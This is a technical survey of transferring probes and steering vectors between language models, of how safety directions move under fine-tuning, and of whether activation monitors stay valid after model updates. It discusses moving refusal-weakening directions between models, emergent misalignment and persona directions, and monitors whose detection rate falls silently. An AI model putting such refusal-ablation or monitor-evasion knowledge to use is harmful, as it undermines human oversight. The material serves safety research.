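The split persisted when probing and steering used the same texts. Across ten layers, it appeared in 59 of 60 combinations, although the ranges of near-best directions overlapped in four of those. The exact best direction for steering is much less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 per cent more strongly than the mean difference, Δμ, but with matched texts that gain vanished in two models and shrank in the third. The mean difference is therefore a reasonable default for steering, and a probe's direction needs testing before being used for steering.

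### How much survived the move

Sadeghi and Becker then fitted ridge maps between the three models in both directions, using 12,800 neutral texts. The table gives the moved vector's performance as a percentage of that of the target model's own vector. Performance is measured as AUROC minus 0.5 for probes, and steering effects are compared with that of the target's mean difference. Each range covers two source models and two concepts.

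| Target | Probe, right rule | Probe, wrong rule | Steering, right rule | Steering, wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 83 to 91 | 74 to 86 | 54 to 70 | −13 to 45 |
| Qwen | 81 to 91 | 62 to 87 | 64 to 93 | −3 to 85 |
| Gemma | 86 to 91 | −10 to 17 | 44 to 72 | 21 to 32 |

Using the wrong rule hurt probes moved into Gemma the most, reducing their performance to around chance. It hurt probes moved between Llama and Qwen less, so a researcher who tested only that pair might not notice the mistake.

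With the right rules, probes kept 81 to 91 per cent and steering vectors kept 44 to 93 per cent. The probe kept the larger share in 11 of 12 cases. This appears to be evidence that models differ less in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed, though several things weaken that conclusion.

The percentages for probes and steering measure different quantities, and AUROC cannot exceed 1. If a probe with an AUROC of 0.97 loses a third of the separation between its classes, measured in standard deviations, its AUROC falls only to about 0.90, so the probe keeps 84 per cent of its original margin above chance. Measured by separation, the moved probes kept 65 to 79 per cent and did better than steering in nine of 12 cases. All the cases come from the same three models, so one unusual model would affect most of them.

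The maps fitted the concept texts poorly, with an R² of 0.13 to 0.47 on texts about truthfulness and sentiment, compared with 0.48 to 0.70 on new neutral text. Some of the steering loss may therefore come from the map rather than from differences between the models. Probes are also arguably easier to transfer than steering vectors, because the probe rule amounts to training a readout. Mδ is only the change in B's activation that tends to accompany a change of δ in A's, and B's later layers may not respond to it as they would to B's own steering vector.

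Sadeghi and Becker had decided beforehand to count 80 per cent or more as strong sharing and less than 50 per cent as weak. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive, mostly because the steering result fell between the two thresholds. One case showed strong sharing of the probe only, and two showed strong sharing of both. The results were clearer for a third concept, whether the model could answer a question. Probes kept 89 to 96 per cent of their performance and steering vectors kept 30 to 79 per cent, and probes kept more for all six pairs by either measure.

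Cosines were again misleading for Gemma. In the two sentiment cases with Gemma as the target, the moved mean difference had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own, no higher than with shuffled labels, yet it produced 72 and 70 per cent of the effect. The rest of the family supports the earlier explanation that Gemma's mean difference has a large inert component. With the covariance adjustment, which suppresses that component, the cosines were positive, reaching 0.50 for directions from Llama and 0.64 for directions from Qwen.

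### Models of one family

Transfer might be easier between models that share a tokenizer and training data. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, mapped between a small and a larger model from each of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. They trained the forward map M and the reverse map N together, with a penalty that pushes each to undo the other. This brings N close to M⁻¹, though the inverse can't be exact when the models' widths differ.

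A probe trained on Pythia-70m and moved to Pythia-160m was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model, averaged over eight classification tasks. Steering vectors transferred less consistently. Chen and colleagues took vectors that make Gemma answer in another language and moved them between its 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions. Some languages transferred almost fully and others hardly at all, and more common languages tended to do better. Vectors for general formatting instructions transferred worse. The pattern resembles that of Sadeghi and Becker, but the probe and steering tests used different pairs of models, so they don't show that probes transfer more easily than steering vectors.

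A linear map from a narrower model to a wider one can reach only a subspace with at most as many dimensions as the narrower model has, so no probe or steering vector from the narrower model can be mapped to a direction outside that subspace.

### Rotation or regression

Procrustes is less prone to fitting noise than regression, but it can't correct for directions that one model stretches more than the other. The evidence is mixed on which works better.

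*Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest result in favour of Procrustes. It maps features from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B into GPT-2, Qwen, Ministral and Llama models. The features already had descriptions, such as "chess". One test used the mapped features to search for the matching hidden units in Llama. The score is the average of one divided by the correct unit's rank, so 1 is perfect. Procrustes scored 0.97, while linear regression scored 0.03, which is close to chance.

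In the steering test, another language model judged how often the output expressed the concept. With steering at a single layer, Procrustes closed 24 to 55 per cent of the gap between the unsteered rate and 100 per cent, compared with 3 to 7 per cent for regression. At one layer of Llama, two simpler methods based on covariance and correlation did slightly better than Procrustes. These figures use the best steering strength for each method with no limit on side effects, so they may overstate how useful the steering would be.

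The comparison is also unfair to regression. Puri and colleagues use the same mapped vector to recognize a concept and to steer towards it. This is correct only if the map is a rotation, so with regression the vector must be mapped incorrectly for one of the two uses. That can't fully explain regression's poor results, because it did worse than Procrustes at both. Its results also got worse as the training set grew from 100,000 to 500,000 texts, which is odd for a well-regularized fit and suggests a problem with this particular regression.

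Sadeghi and Becker found a much smaller difference. Procrustes moved probes about as well as ridge regression in ten of 12 cases. It did clearly worse for sentiment probes moved into Gemma, keeping 57 and 76 per cent compared with 86 and 91 for ridge. They didn't test steering with Procrustes. Fitting both maps takes little effort and can show how the models differ. If only ridge works, the models probably stretch some directions differently.

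### Which layers to pair

Researchers usually pair layers at the same relative depth, for example layer 14 of 32 with layer 21 of 48. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) instead train a network to set how much each source layer contributes to each target layer, depending on the prompt. The weighted mixture of source layers then passes through a shared linear map and a small nonlinear network.

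Across 42 ordered pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the weights formed a band around the same relative depth. Keeping only the highest-weighted source layer made the reconstruction much worse, so a layer in one model seems to correspond to several neighbouring layers in another.

The gain for probes was modest. Sudakov and colleagues transferred a probe that detects false answers to trivia questions and got AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.69, compared with 0.65 to 0.66 when they paired layers by relative depth. In one direction between a larger and a smaller model, the gain was 0.004, less than the variation between training runs.

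They also transferred directions that weaken refusal between models, and their method reproduced the effect better than the alternatives on three sets of harmful requests. A weakness found in one open model may therefore carry over to others without new labelled data, so they recommend safety evaluations and access controls.

The nonlinear network can't be reduced to a single matrix, so it maps a steering vector to a different vector for every prompt. That may help performance, but it makes it harder to say that two models share a direction.

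### Whether a similarity score predicts transfer

A score such as CKA would save effort if it showed in advance whether a probe will transfer. Ordinary CKA mostly reflects high-variance differences between prompts. In *Contrastive-Difference CKA Reveals Concept-Specific Structural Alignment Across Language Model Architectures*, Gao (2026) therefore subtracts each item's activation without the concept from its activation with it, then uses CKA to compare the two models' tables of differences.

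This version separated concepts that standard CKA couldn't. The result was statistically significant for five of six concepts, but not for safety (p = 0.08). The geometric match was moderate, while transfer was nearly perfect. Gao offers the score for spotting unusual model families, not for predicting transfer accuracy. If transfer is nearly perfect everywhere, any score has little variation to predict.

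Raw CKA values are no better a guide to transfer. The forum post *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families* reports debiased CKA of at most about 0.2 between small models from different families. A study described below found 0.76 between families using averaged activations for single words. Any CKA cut-off for "similar enough to transfer" would depend on the inputs as much as on the models.

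Sudakov and colleagues also tried using CKA to choose the layer mixture, but those probes did worst of all, with AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.60. This may be partly because of how they turned scores into weights. Without rescaling, their formula gives no layer more than 2.7 times the weight of another, so the mixture could have blurred together layers with different CKA scores.

A map that fits well can still transfer steering vectors poorly. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, maps into Gemma had the highest R² on neutral text, about 0.70, but truthfulness steering vectors worked worst there. R² on concept text broadly matched the steering results, since it was higher for sentiment than for truthfulness and sentiment vectors mostly transferred better. With only two concepts, this is a weak guide, and the reliable test is still to use the transferred vector on a small labelled set in the target model.

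### Where to fit the map

One could fit a map to the token embeddings, where a token's vector doesn't yet depend on context, or to the layer where the probe is applied. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) argue in *Double Trouble* that agreement at the embeddings can hide disagreement deeper in the model.

One study trained 40 models of 310 million parameters, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight other languages. For each pair of models, it fitted a rotation between them on 3,000 common English words and tested it on 1,000 other English concepts. It placed each concept on 50 scales, such as white to red, by projecting the concept's vector onto the line between the vectors for the two end words. It measured the disagreement between two models as the average difference between their projections, minus the difference expected between English-only models with different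 random seeds.

The excess was 0.014 at the token embeddings and 0.386 in the contextual activations, with a peak in the middle layers. The peak remained when all vectors were scaled to length one, so longer activations don't explain it. It was smaller, but still present, when both models were trained on the same amount of English.

Mukherjee and colleagues report the same 0.386 whether they fit the rotation to the embeddings or to the contextual activations, and conclude that the fit isn't responsible for the gap. The two results had to match, because each model's scale runs between that model's own vectors for the end words. Rotating a model's activations turns the concept and the scale together, so the projection doesn't change. The experiment therefore can't show where to fit a rotation.

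Models with similar embedding geometry can differ in their deeper geometry, though not by every measure. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared each concept's 25 nearest neighbours, the excess disagreement was larger in the embeddings (0.029) than in the contextual activations (0.015).

One could test which layer to fit the map at by using it to carry the white-to-red direction from one model to the other, then scoring the other model's activations with that direction. The test would compare a map fitted at the embeddings with one fitted at the layer where the probe reads. Until someone does this, fitting at the probe's layer is safer because it doesn't assume that the two models transform their embeddings in the same way.

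### Comparing directions by their effect on outputs

Two steering vectors can look different because of components that have no effect on what the model does, as happens in Gemma, and mapping between activations doesn't solve this problem. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compare directions by their effects instead.

Let u_t be the vector that a model's last step uses to score word t. Let J be the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change at a middle layer changes the final activations, averaged over many texts and summed over the current and later positions. Then

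v_t = Jᵀu_t

is the direction that most increases the score of word t. To a first approximation, and ignoring the final rescaling, adding δ at the middle layer changes that score by v_t·δ.

Under a change of coordinates, v_t follows the probe rule and δ follows the steering rule, so the product v_t·δ stays the same. This suggests that one could compare two steering vectors without a map between the models by computing v_t·δ for thousands of words in each model and correlating the two lists. Components of δ that don't affect the output wouldn't affect the correlation. Murphy and Brostow didn't try this on safety directions, but their experiments test the word vectors.

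They first compared how 23 language models from five families arrange the vectors v_t of 1,456 words. Debiased CKA between models from different families averaged 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.76 for ordinary activations, 0.64 for the output vectors u_t, and 0.002 with the words shuffled.

They then fitted a rotation on the vectors of 6,000 words and used it to move the vectors of 300 other words between models. Both sides of the map hold the same kind of vector, so there is no rule to choose. A push towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", so they checked the effect on about 2,500 other words. The rank correlation between these side effects and those of the target model's own vector was 0.78 at mid-depth and 0.72 in late layers. A ridge map reached 0.85 and 0.78, and shuffled word pairs gave zero or less.

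Ridge regression improved on rotation mostly by correcting for stretching. When Murphy and Brostow whitened the source vectors, rotated them and then gave them the target's covariance, the correlations rose to 0.84 and 0.77, almost the same as for ridge. For these vectors, at least, the choice between rotation and regression matters much less than in *Atlas-Alignment*.

The rotation even worked across kinds of data. A vector from a text-only Llama model made a model that processes images identify an elephant in a photograph of a dog. But vectors moved between language models and image classifiers trained without text had only 20 to 23 per cent of the effect of the target model's own vectors.

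Output effects aren't clearly better than ordinary activations as a basis for moving vectors between language models. Maps fitted on ordinary activations did slightly better in the same kind of test, with correlations of 0.81 for a rotation and 0.89 for ridge regression. When each model received its own vector for a word, the side effects in two different models correlated at only about 0.45, so the models respond to equivalent steering in partly different ways.

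For safety work, the method also has to go beyond single words, because a refusal can begin with "I", "Sorry" or "Unfortunately". A model may also switch to refusing abruptly once the steering is strong enough, and an average of small first-order effects could miss that. The main tests used base models, which haven't been trained when to refuse.

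## Measuring how far a safety direction moves between checkpoints

A fine-tuned model starts with its base model's coordinates, so a researcher can compare directions in the two models without fitting a map between them. The direction studied most often is the safety direction, which is the difference between the mean activations on unsafe and safe prompts, scaled to length one. Researchers track it to learn whether training damaged a model's safety, or whether a probe built on the old model still works. Fine-tuning often moves the safety direction a long way, but the distance has predicted neither well.

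### Three measurements without a fitted map

Let Δ₀ be the mean difference between unsafe and safe prompts in the base model, before scaling, and Δ₁ the same difference in the fine-tuned model. Three measurements are common:

- the angle θ between the safety directions, where cos θ = Δ₀·Δ₁ / (‖Δ₀‖‖Δ₁‖)
- the separation ratio, ‖Δ₁‖/‖Δ₀‖
- the projection v·x̄, where v is a direction fixed in advance and x̄ is a model's average activation over some texts

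In the toy model with a harm coordinate and a length coordinate, each change below affects only one of them. The projection here is the average harm coordinate of all four prompts.

| Change after fine-tuning | Angle | Separation ratio | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turn | 90° | 1 | 0 |
| Harm coordinate changes sign | 180° | 1 | 0 |
| All activations halve | 0° | 0.5 | 0 |
| All activations shift by (3, 0) | 0° | 1 | 3 |

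Fitting a rotation between the checkpoints first would reduce both the 90 and 180 degree angles to zero. The separation ratio would stay the same because rotations preserve lengths. Any angle left after the fit shows whether the safety direction moved relative to everything else. This can be useful, but it doesn't show whether the old probe still points in the right direction.

### Eight successors of four base models

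Tsatsos measured both how far a probe's direction rotated between checkpoints and whether the probe still worked. The study used four base models, each with two successors: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model made by distillation, meaning fine-tuning on 800,000 samples curated with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

The prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests. Tsatsos ran them without a chat template, averaged the activations over the last eight tokens, and trained logistic regression probes on the base model. The 18 prompt types formed eight groups, each pairing safe prompts with unsafe ones that use the same alarming words. Each probe was trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth, first in the base model and then, without refitting, in its successors.

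| Base model | AUROC on base | Distilled: angle | Distilled: AUROC change | Chat: angle | Chat: AUROC change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

The safety direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees, while AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, which was not used to train the probes, AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053. These results rule out a large loss in these models but not a small one. The 95 per cent interval for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B has a lower bound of −0.045, and Tsatsos notes that the XSTest intervals are too narrow because any two test rounds share most of their training prompts.

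### Why an unchanged probe can survive a rotation

Suppose the difference between the class means changes from (4, 0) to (4, 2.5), a rotation of 32 degrees. A probe that reads only the first coordinate measures a gap of 4 between the classes at both checkpoints. If activations within each class have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, a new probe that also uses the second coordinate could get a gap of √(4² + 2.5²), or about 4.7. The old probe gets 4/4.7 of that gap, which is 0.85, or cos 32°. It performs as well as it did on the base model but misses the improvement available from the second coordinate.

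Tsatsos uses this cosine rule as a reference point. Let d′ be the distance between the class averages along a probe's weights, in standard deviations. For bell-shaped scores with equal spread,

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If rotation were the only problem, the old probe would keep a share cos θ of the d′ that a newly trained probe achieves on the successor.

New probes scored 0.003 to 0.052 higher on every successor than the original probe did on the base model. Applying the cosine rule to the new probes' average AUROCs predicts that the old probes' AUROCs will change by −0.04 to 0.00 on the distilled models. Even a 35-degree rotation should therefore reduce AUROC only slightly, so the measured results are less surprising than they seem from the angles alone.

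On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88 to 98 per cent of the available separation, slightly more than the 82 to 86 per cent that the rule predicts from the angles. This could happen if the safety direction turned partly towards directions along which activations vary a lot within each class. In the example, if the second coordinate has a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, a new probe gains little from it and the old one keeps 98 per cent of the available separation. Tsatsos treats the pattern as exploratory because it is based on four model families and doesn't appear in the chat models.

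### Whether 30 degrees is a lot

To have something to compare the angle with, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. Of these, 35 came from every way of splitting the eight prompt groups into two sets of four. The other three used labels for whether a prompt began with "How", whether it contained a capitalized word after the first word, and whether it was longer than the median.

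Distillation rotated the control directions by similar amounts. The safety direction moved slightly more than all 35 splits in three families and slightly less than all of them in the fourth, by about 0.01 in cosine. The direction for prompt length moved further than the safety direction in every family. The 35 splits rearrange the same eight groups, so they amount to far fewer than 35 independent comparisons, but they give no evidence that distillation affected the safety direction in particular. A researcher who measured only the safety direction could easily have reported its 30-degree rotation as damage to the model's safety.

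Sampling noise also produces an angle. If someone estimates one direction twice, from separate samples of n prompts per class, the expected cosine is roughly

‖Δ‖² / (‖Δ‖² + 2s²d/n)

where s is the standard deviation per coordinate within a class and d is the number of coordinates. With ‖Δ‖ = 10, s = 1, d = 4,096 and n = 100, this gives 0.55, an angle of 57 degrees with no change in the model at all. The noise is usually smaller in practice, because real activations vary in fewer directions and both checkpoints receive the same prompts. Tsatsos corrected for it by splitting the prompts in half 200 times, which changed no cosine by more than 0.03. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports another useful check, bootstrap cosines, which show how much a refusal direction varies when one recomputes it from resampled prompts.

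The angle also depends on how the activations are scaled. Tsatsos divided both checkpoints' activations by the base model's standard deviation for each coordinate. Using each model's own standard deviations instead changed the cosines by at most 0.013. Without any scaling, the average cosine for the distilled Qwen2.5-32B rose from 0.861 to 0.976, reducing the angle from about 31 degrees to 13. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the unscaled cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were left out, because a few very large coordinates dominated it. Angles from studies that scale activations differently therefore can't be compared.

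### What the surviving probe reads

A probe that mostly detects alarming words will keep working in any successor model that still represents those words. To check for this, Tsatsos trained classifiers on the text alone. The best one, which counted sequences of three to five characters, reached an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below the probes' 0.878 to 0.931. Prompt length alone scored 0.508.

On OR-Bench, the text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840. The Llama-3.1-8B probe had the smallest lead over the classifier, at 0.03. That this probe still worked on OR-Bench is weak evidence that the successors kept a representation of harm, because much of what it detected could also be detected from spelling. The Qwen2.5-32B probe gives better evidence because it led the classifier by 0.20 on both sets.

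A probe can also keep working after training because the training hardly changed the model. This happened with the checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning alone, whose activations stayed almost identical to the base model's. In a preliminary run with less complete records, Tsatsos found that these checkpoints' safety directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 with the base model's, and that AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left them out of the main study because they had changed too little to show whether a probe keeps working when the model changes. These results don't show that reinforcement learning generally leaves safety directions unchanged.

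### Movement and behaviour

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) measured whether the model refused harmful requests, which Tsatsos didn't do. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on programming, German summaries and science questions in turn. Some runs also included 500 safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with helpful answers. In those runs, they trained the model on these answers, penalized it for departing from the base model's output scores on them, or did both. The table gives averages over three task orders.

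| Training of Mistral-7B | Cosine with base direction | Separation ratio | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base for comparison) | 1 | 1 | 52.1% |
| Tasks only | 0.737 | 0.72 | 69.6% |
| Tasks and safety answers | 0.718 | 0.84 | 1.0% |
| Tasks and matching base outputs | 0.976 | 1.01 | 46.7% |
| Tasks and both | 0.960 | 0.99 | 7.1% |

The direction turned by nearly the same angle in the least safe model (43 degrees) and the model that answered the fewest harmful requests (44 degrees), and the separation ratio fell in both. Keeping the old direction mostly preserved the old behaviour, which for Mistral was not very safe. The model trained on the safety answers also refused more harmless requests that sound dangerous, 66 per cent, up from 13 per cent.

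The harmful and harmless prompts used to find the direction came from different datasets, so part of the movement may reflect differences in style. An intervention also suggests that the direction doesn't fully account for refusal. In Llama-3-8B, removing the base model's own refusal direction from its activations eliminated 69 per cent of refusals. After training on safety answers, removing the new model's own direction eliminated only 6 per cent. The new model still refused nearly every harmful request, but apparently by means that a single direction at one layer doesn't capture.

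In the publicly released fine-tunes tested in *Safety Direction Adapter*, the cosine with the original refusal direction was also only weakly related to an overall score for safety, misuse in cyberattacks, unnecessary refusals and general ability. Two fine-tunes of Qwen3-1.7B lost 14 and 10 points on this score even though their refusal directions had hardly moved.

### Separation ratios across seven concepts

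Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) give the most extensive evidence for the separation ratio in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They trained four chat models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, using ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning with a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs, or reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. They computed the ratio for refusal, sycophancy, stereotypes, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), self-awareness, power-seeking and coordination with other AI systems. For each concept, they used the layer that best separated its positive and negative examples.

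Ordinary fine-tuning brought the two classes closer together for some concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, but had less effect on stereotypes and coordination. Reinforcement learning left the ratios near 1. Across checkpoints, changes in the ratio correlated positively with changes in behaviour for refusal and self-awareness (both +0.81), stereotypes (+0.69), corrigibility (+0.65) and coordination (+0.57), and negatively for sycophancy (−0.78) and power-seeking (−0.95).

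The negative signs may arise because the behavioural score runs the opposite way, as Elcock and colleagues suggest. Their other suggestion, that a direction encodes the *absence* of a behaviour, can't explain the signs, because swapping the positive and negative examples reverses Δ but leaves its length unchanged. An auditor who doesn't know the sign in advance can't tell from a falling ratio whether the behaviour got better or worse.

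The correlations may also overstate how well the ratio would work on a new model. The published intervals imply about 20 checkpoints per concept, all from four original models. Checkpoints from one training run aren't independent, and two quantities that both drift during training will correlate even if neither affects the other.

### A ratio that falls without any loss

If fine-tuning shrinks every activation by 10 per cent, the separation ratio is 0.90, but the classes overlap as much as before and a newly trained probe would have the same AUROC. RMSNorm would also cancel the shrinkage before the next layer.

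The refusal ratios that Elcock and colleagues quote are in this range. For Qwen2.5-3B trained on mathematics, the ratio was 0.87 with the weakest penalty and 0.92 with stronger ones. Their appendix plots AUROC by layer to justify the choice of layers, but it doesn't correct the ratios for activation size or the spread within each class. The steadier ratios for stereotypes and coordination are some evidence against a uniform shrinkage, but they don't exclude it, since each concept has its own layer and activations could have shrunk at only some layers.

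Dividing by the spread would settle the question. Let s be the standard deviation of activations within each class, measured along Δ. The normalized ratio is

(‖Δ₁‖/s₁) / (‖Δ₀‖/s₀)

| Change | Separation ratio | Normalized ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All activations shrink by 10% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Class averages move 10% closer, spread unchanged | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Spread grows by half, averages unchanged | 1.00 | 0.67 |

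If the refusal ratios of 0.87 to 0.92 became about 1 after this correction, the "compression" would be a change of scale. The researcher should find Δ on one set of prompts and measure the distance and spread along it on another, because a direction estimated from a few prompts separates those same prompts too well. Dividing by the average length of the activations is a weaker correction because it removes a uniform shrinkage but misses the change in the last row. *RefusalGuard* (2026) instead tracks how much of a harmful prompt's activation lies in a set of refusal directions. It also tracks the cosine between the activation and that part, and this cosine doesn't depend on the activation's length.

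### Projecting three models onto one direction

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, July 2025) uses a projection to explain emergent misalignment, the finding that a model fine-tuned on insecure code can start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. It compares three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruct model trained from it, and a misaligned model made by fine-tuning the instruct model on insecure code.

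1. Run the base and instruct models on the insecure code examples and take the activations of the first 64 tokens of each answer.
2. At each layer, subtract the base model's average from the instruct model's. Giordani calls the result the alignment direction.
3. Project all three models' activations onto it.

The misaligned model stayed close to the instruct model in early layers but moved towards the base model from about layer 30. Giordani concluded that training on insecure code had eroded the earlier alignment, allowing the base model's behaviour to return.

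A projection measures position along a line but not distance from it. If the base model is at (0, 0), the instruct model at (10, 0) and the misaligned model at (6, 8), the misaligned model's projection onto the line through the other two is 6, so it appears to have gone 40 per cent of the way back to the base model. Yet it is still 10 from the base model, the same distance as the instruct model, and most of its movement was perpendicular to that line. Reporting the distance from the line, here 8, alongside the projection would reveal this.

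The direction also contains everything else that instruction training changed, including tone, formatting and confidence. Giordani found the same pattern with directions computed from ordinary programming answers and from truthful answers to trivia questions, and took this as a sign that the erosion is general. But we would equally expect this pattern if the direction mostly reflects a chat model's style.

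The output probabilities fit this less specific reading. The average log probability of an ordinary programming answer was −91 in the instruct model, −58 in the base model and −39 in the misaligned model. For toxic answers, the figures were −235, −171 and −165. The misaligned model thus gave both harmless and toxic answers a higher probability than the instruct model did. A simple return to the base model's behavior would not explain the programming result, because the misaligned model's log probability was well above the base model's.

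Giordani did not project a model fine-tuned on secure code, which would have tested whether any further training on code causes the same retreat. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) included such controls in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, using general-purpose Qwen2.5 models. The retreat was large but not specific to misalignment, whereas movement along a nearly perpendicular "persona" direction, computed from misaligned minus aligned answers, was. Adding this direction to another model with the same pretraining produced misaligned answers 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 1.1 per cent for random directions.

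Nadaf (2026) tested a stronger intervention in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Nadaf found four persona directions per layer in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model before any harmful training, then removed them from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. The intervention also prevented the model from learning to give the bad advice, so it may have blocked the training task rather than only stopping misalignment from spreading beyond it.

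These experiments make a specific change a more likely cause of the harmful answers than a general loss of alignment. They don't rule out some general loss, and the persona directions may have existed before instruction training. The projection is compatible with both explanations.

### An order of measurements

The controls are as important as the measurements. It makes sense to check first whether anything moved, then whether the old probe still works, and to look at the geometry only after that.

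| Measurement | Control it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Change in each prompt's activation | The same change between two fine-tuning runs that differ only in random seed |
| 2. AUROC of the old probe, unchanged | A newly trained probe and a text-only classifier, on two sets of prompts |
| 3. Angle between safety directions, scaled by the base model | Directions for unrelated labels, and the angle from resampling the prompts |
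| 4. Normalized separation ratio | The same ratio for unrelated concepts |
| 5. Projection onto a fixed direction, with distance from the line | A fine-tune of the same size on harmless data |
| 6. Refusal rates with and without the direction removed | Harmless requests that sound dangerous, and removal of a random direction |

If step 1 shows that activations have barely changed, steps 2 to 5 will show little, though a small change can still matter for behaviour. A team that only wants to keep using a probe can stop after step 2. A claim that training made a model less safe needs step 6, whatever the angle between the two checkpoints' directions.

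## Keeping an activation monitor valid after a model update

An unchanged AUROC shows that an old probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, but a monitor also has to decide which prompts to flag. A team typically trains a probe on one version of a model, chooses a score threshold that flags, say, 1 per cent of benign prompts, and leaves both alone. When the developer replaces the model, the monitor applies the old probe and threshold to the new model's activations. Two 2026 studies seem to disagree about what goes wrong and how to repair it, largely because one measured the ranking and the other measured results at the threshold.

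### Ranking and the operating point

A monitor's operating point consists of two rates at its threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts it flags, and the detection rate (or true-positive rate) is the share of harmful prompts it flags. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so it can stay constant while both rates change.

Suppose benign scores follow a standard normal distribution, and harmful scores have the same spread around a mean of 3. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1 per cent of benign prompts. If an update raises every score by one unit, harmful prompts outrank benign ones as often as before. But the same threshold now flags every benign prompt that originally scored above 1.33, which is 9.2 per cent of them.

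| Change to every score | AUROC | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 1.0% | 75% |
| Rises by 1 | 0.983 | 9.2% | 95% |
| Falls by 1 | 0.983 | 0.04% | 37% |
| Grows by half | 0.983 | 6.0% | 93% |

A drop in detection rate is more dangerous than a rise in false alarms, because people quickly notice a flood of false alarms, whereas a monitor that catches half as much as before just raises fewer alerts.

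A constant shift in the activations is enough to cause the rise or the fall, because adding one vector c to every activation changes every probe score by w·c. Own-mean centring and mean differences both hide this shift.

### Updates that damage the ranking

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested how often a monitor's AUROC falls after a model update. It used two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and four kinds of monitor, meant to detect harmful requests, personal data, high-stakes situations and requests that a model should refuse. Each monitor was a linear probe that read the activation at the last token of the prompt, at one of six layers.

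The probes were then tested, without retraining, after each of twelve model updates. Five were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs fewer resources to run. Three used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices to add to them, and three more merged those matrices into the weights. The last used QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantized model.

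Duan set the criteria before the full run. A probe needed an AUROC of at least 0.75 on the original model to qualify. It counted as stale if its AUROC then fell by 0.05 or more, or ended below 0.70.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Lost 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| Merged LoRA | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
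| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Quantization is meant to preserve a model's outputs, and it apparently also preserves most of the information these probes use. There is less evidence about how it affects other uses of a safety direction. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) discusses a study that found a cosine of 0.996 between refusal directions before and after quantization. That study reported neither how many prompts were used to compute the cosine nor how often attacks succeeded against the quantized model, so the figure is hard to interpret.

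The damage also depended heavily on what the monitor was meant to detect. Probes for personal data lost 0.05 or more in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 36 per cent for harmful requests, 21 per cent for high-stakes situations and 8 per cent for requests to refuse. Two of the fine-tuning updates trained the models to remove personal data from text, which may partly explain the 57 per cent figure.

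Retraining a probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUROC, so in most cases the information had survived. Duan therefore tried a repair that needs no labels, which maps the new model's activations back to the old model's and feeds them to the old probe. This repaired all 111 stale cases in a set of 216. Maps fitted on wrongly paired prompts made the probes worse.

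A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half the lost AUROC, which is a lenient test, but the actual recovery was greater. Probes for personal data returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally, and probes for harmful requests ended slightly above their original level.

### Updates that move the operating point

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured both rates at the old threshold. They studied 16 public updates to open models of up to 9 billion parameters and tested two of the updates on two datasets, for a total of 18 cases. They trained each probe on 4,000 prompts, selected the layer where it worked best, and set the threshold to flag 1 per cent of benign prompts.

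They say a monitor "fails closed" if its false-positive rate at least doubles, and "fails open" if the rate falls by half or more. Ten cases failed closed and one failed open. AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058, and none of the 18 probes was stale by Duan's criteria. The table shows five of the cases.

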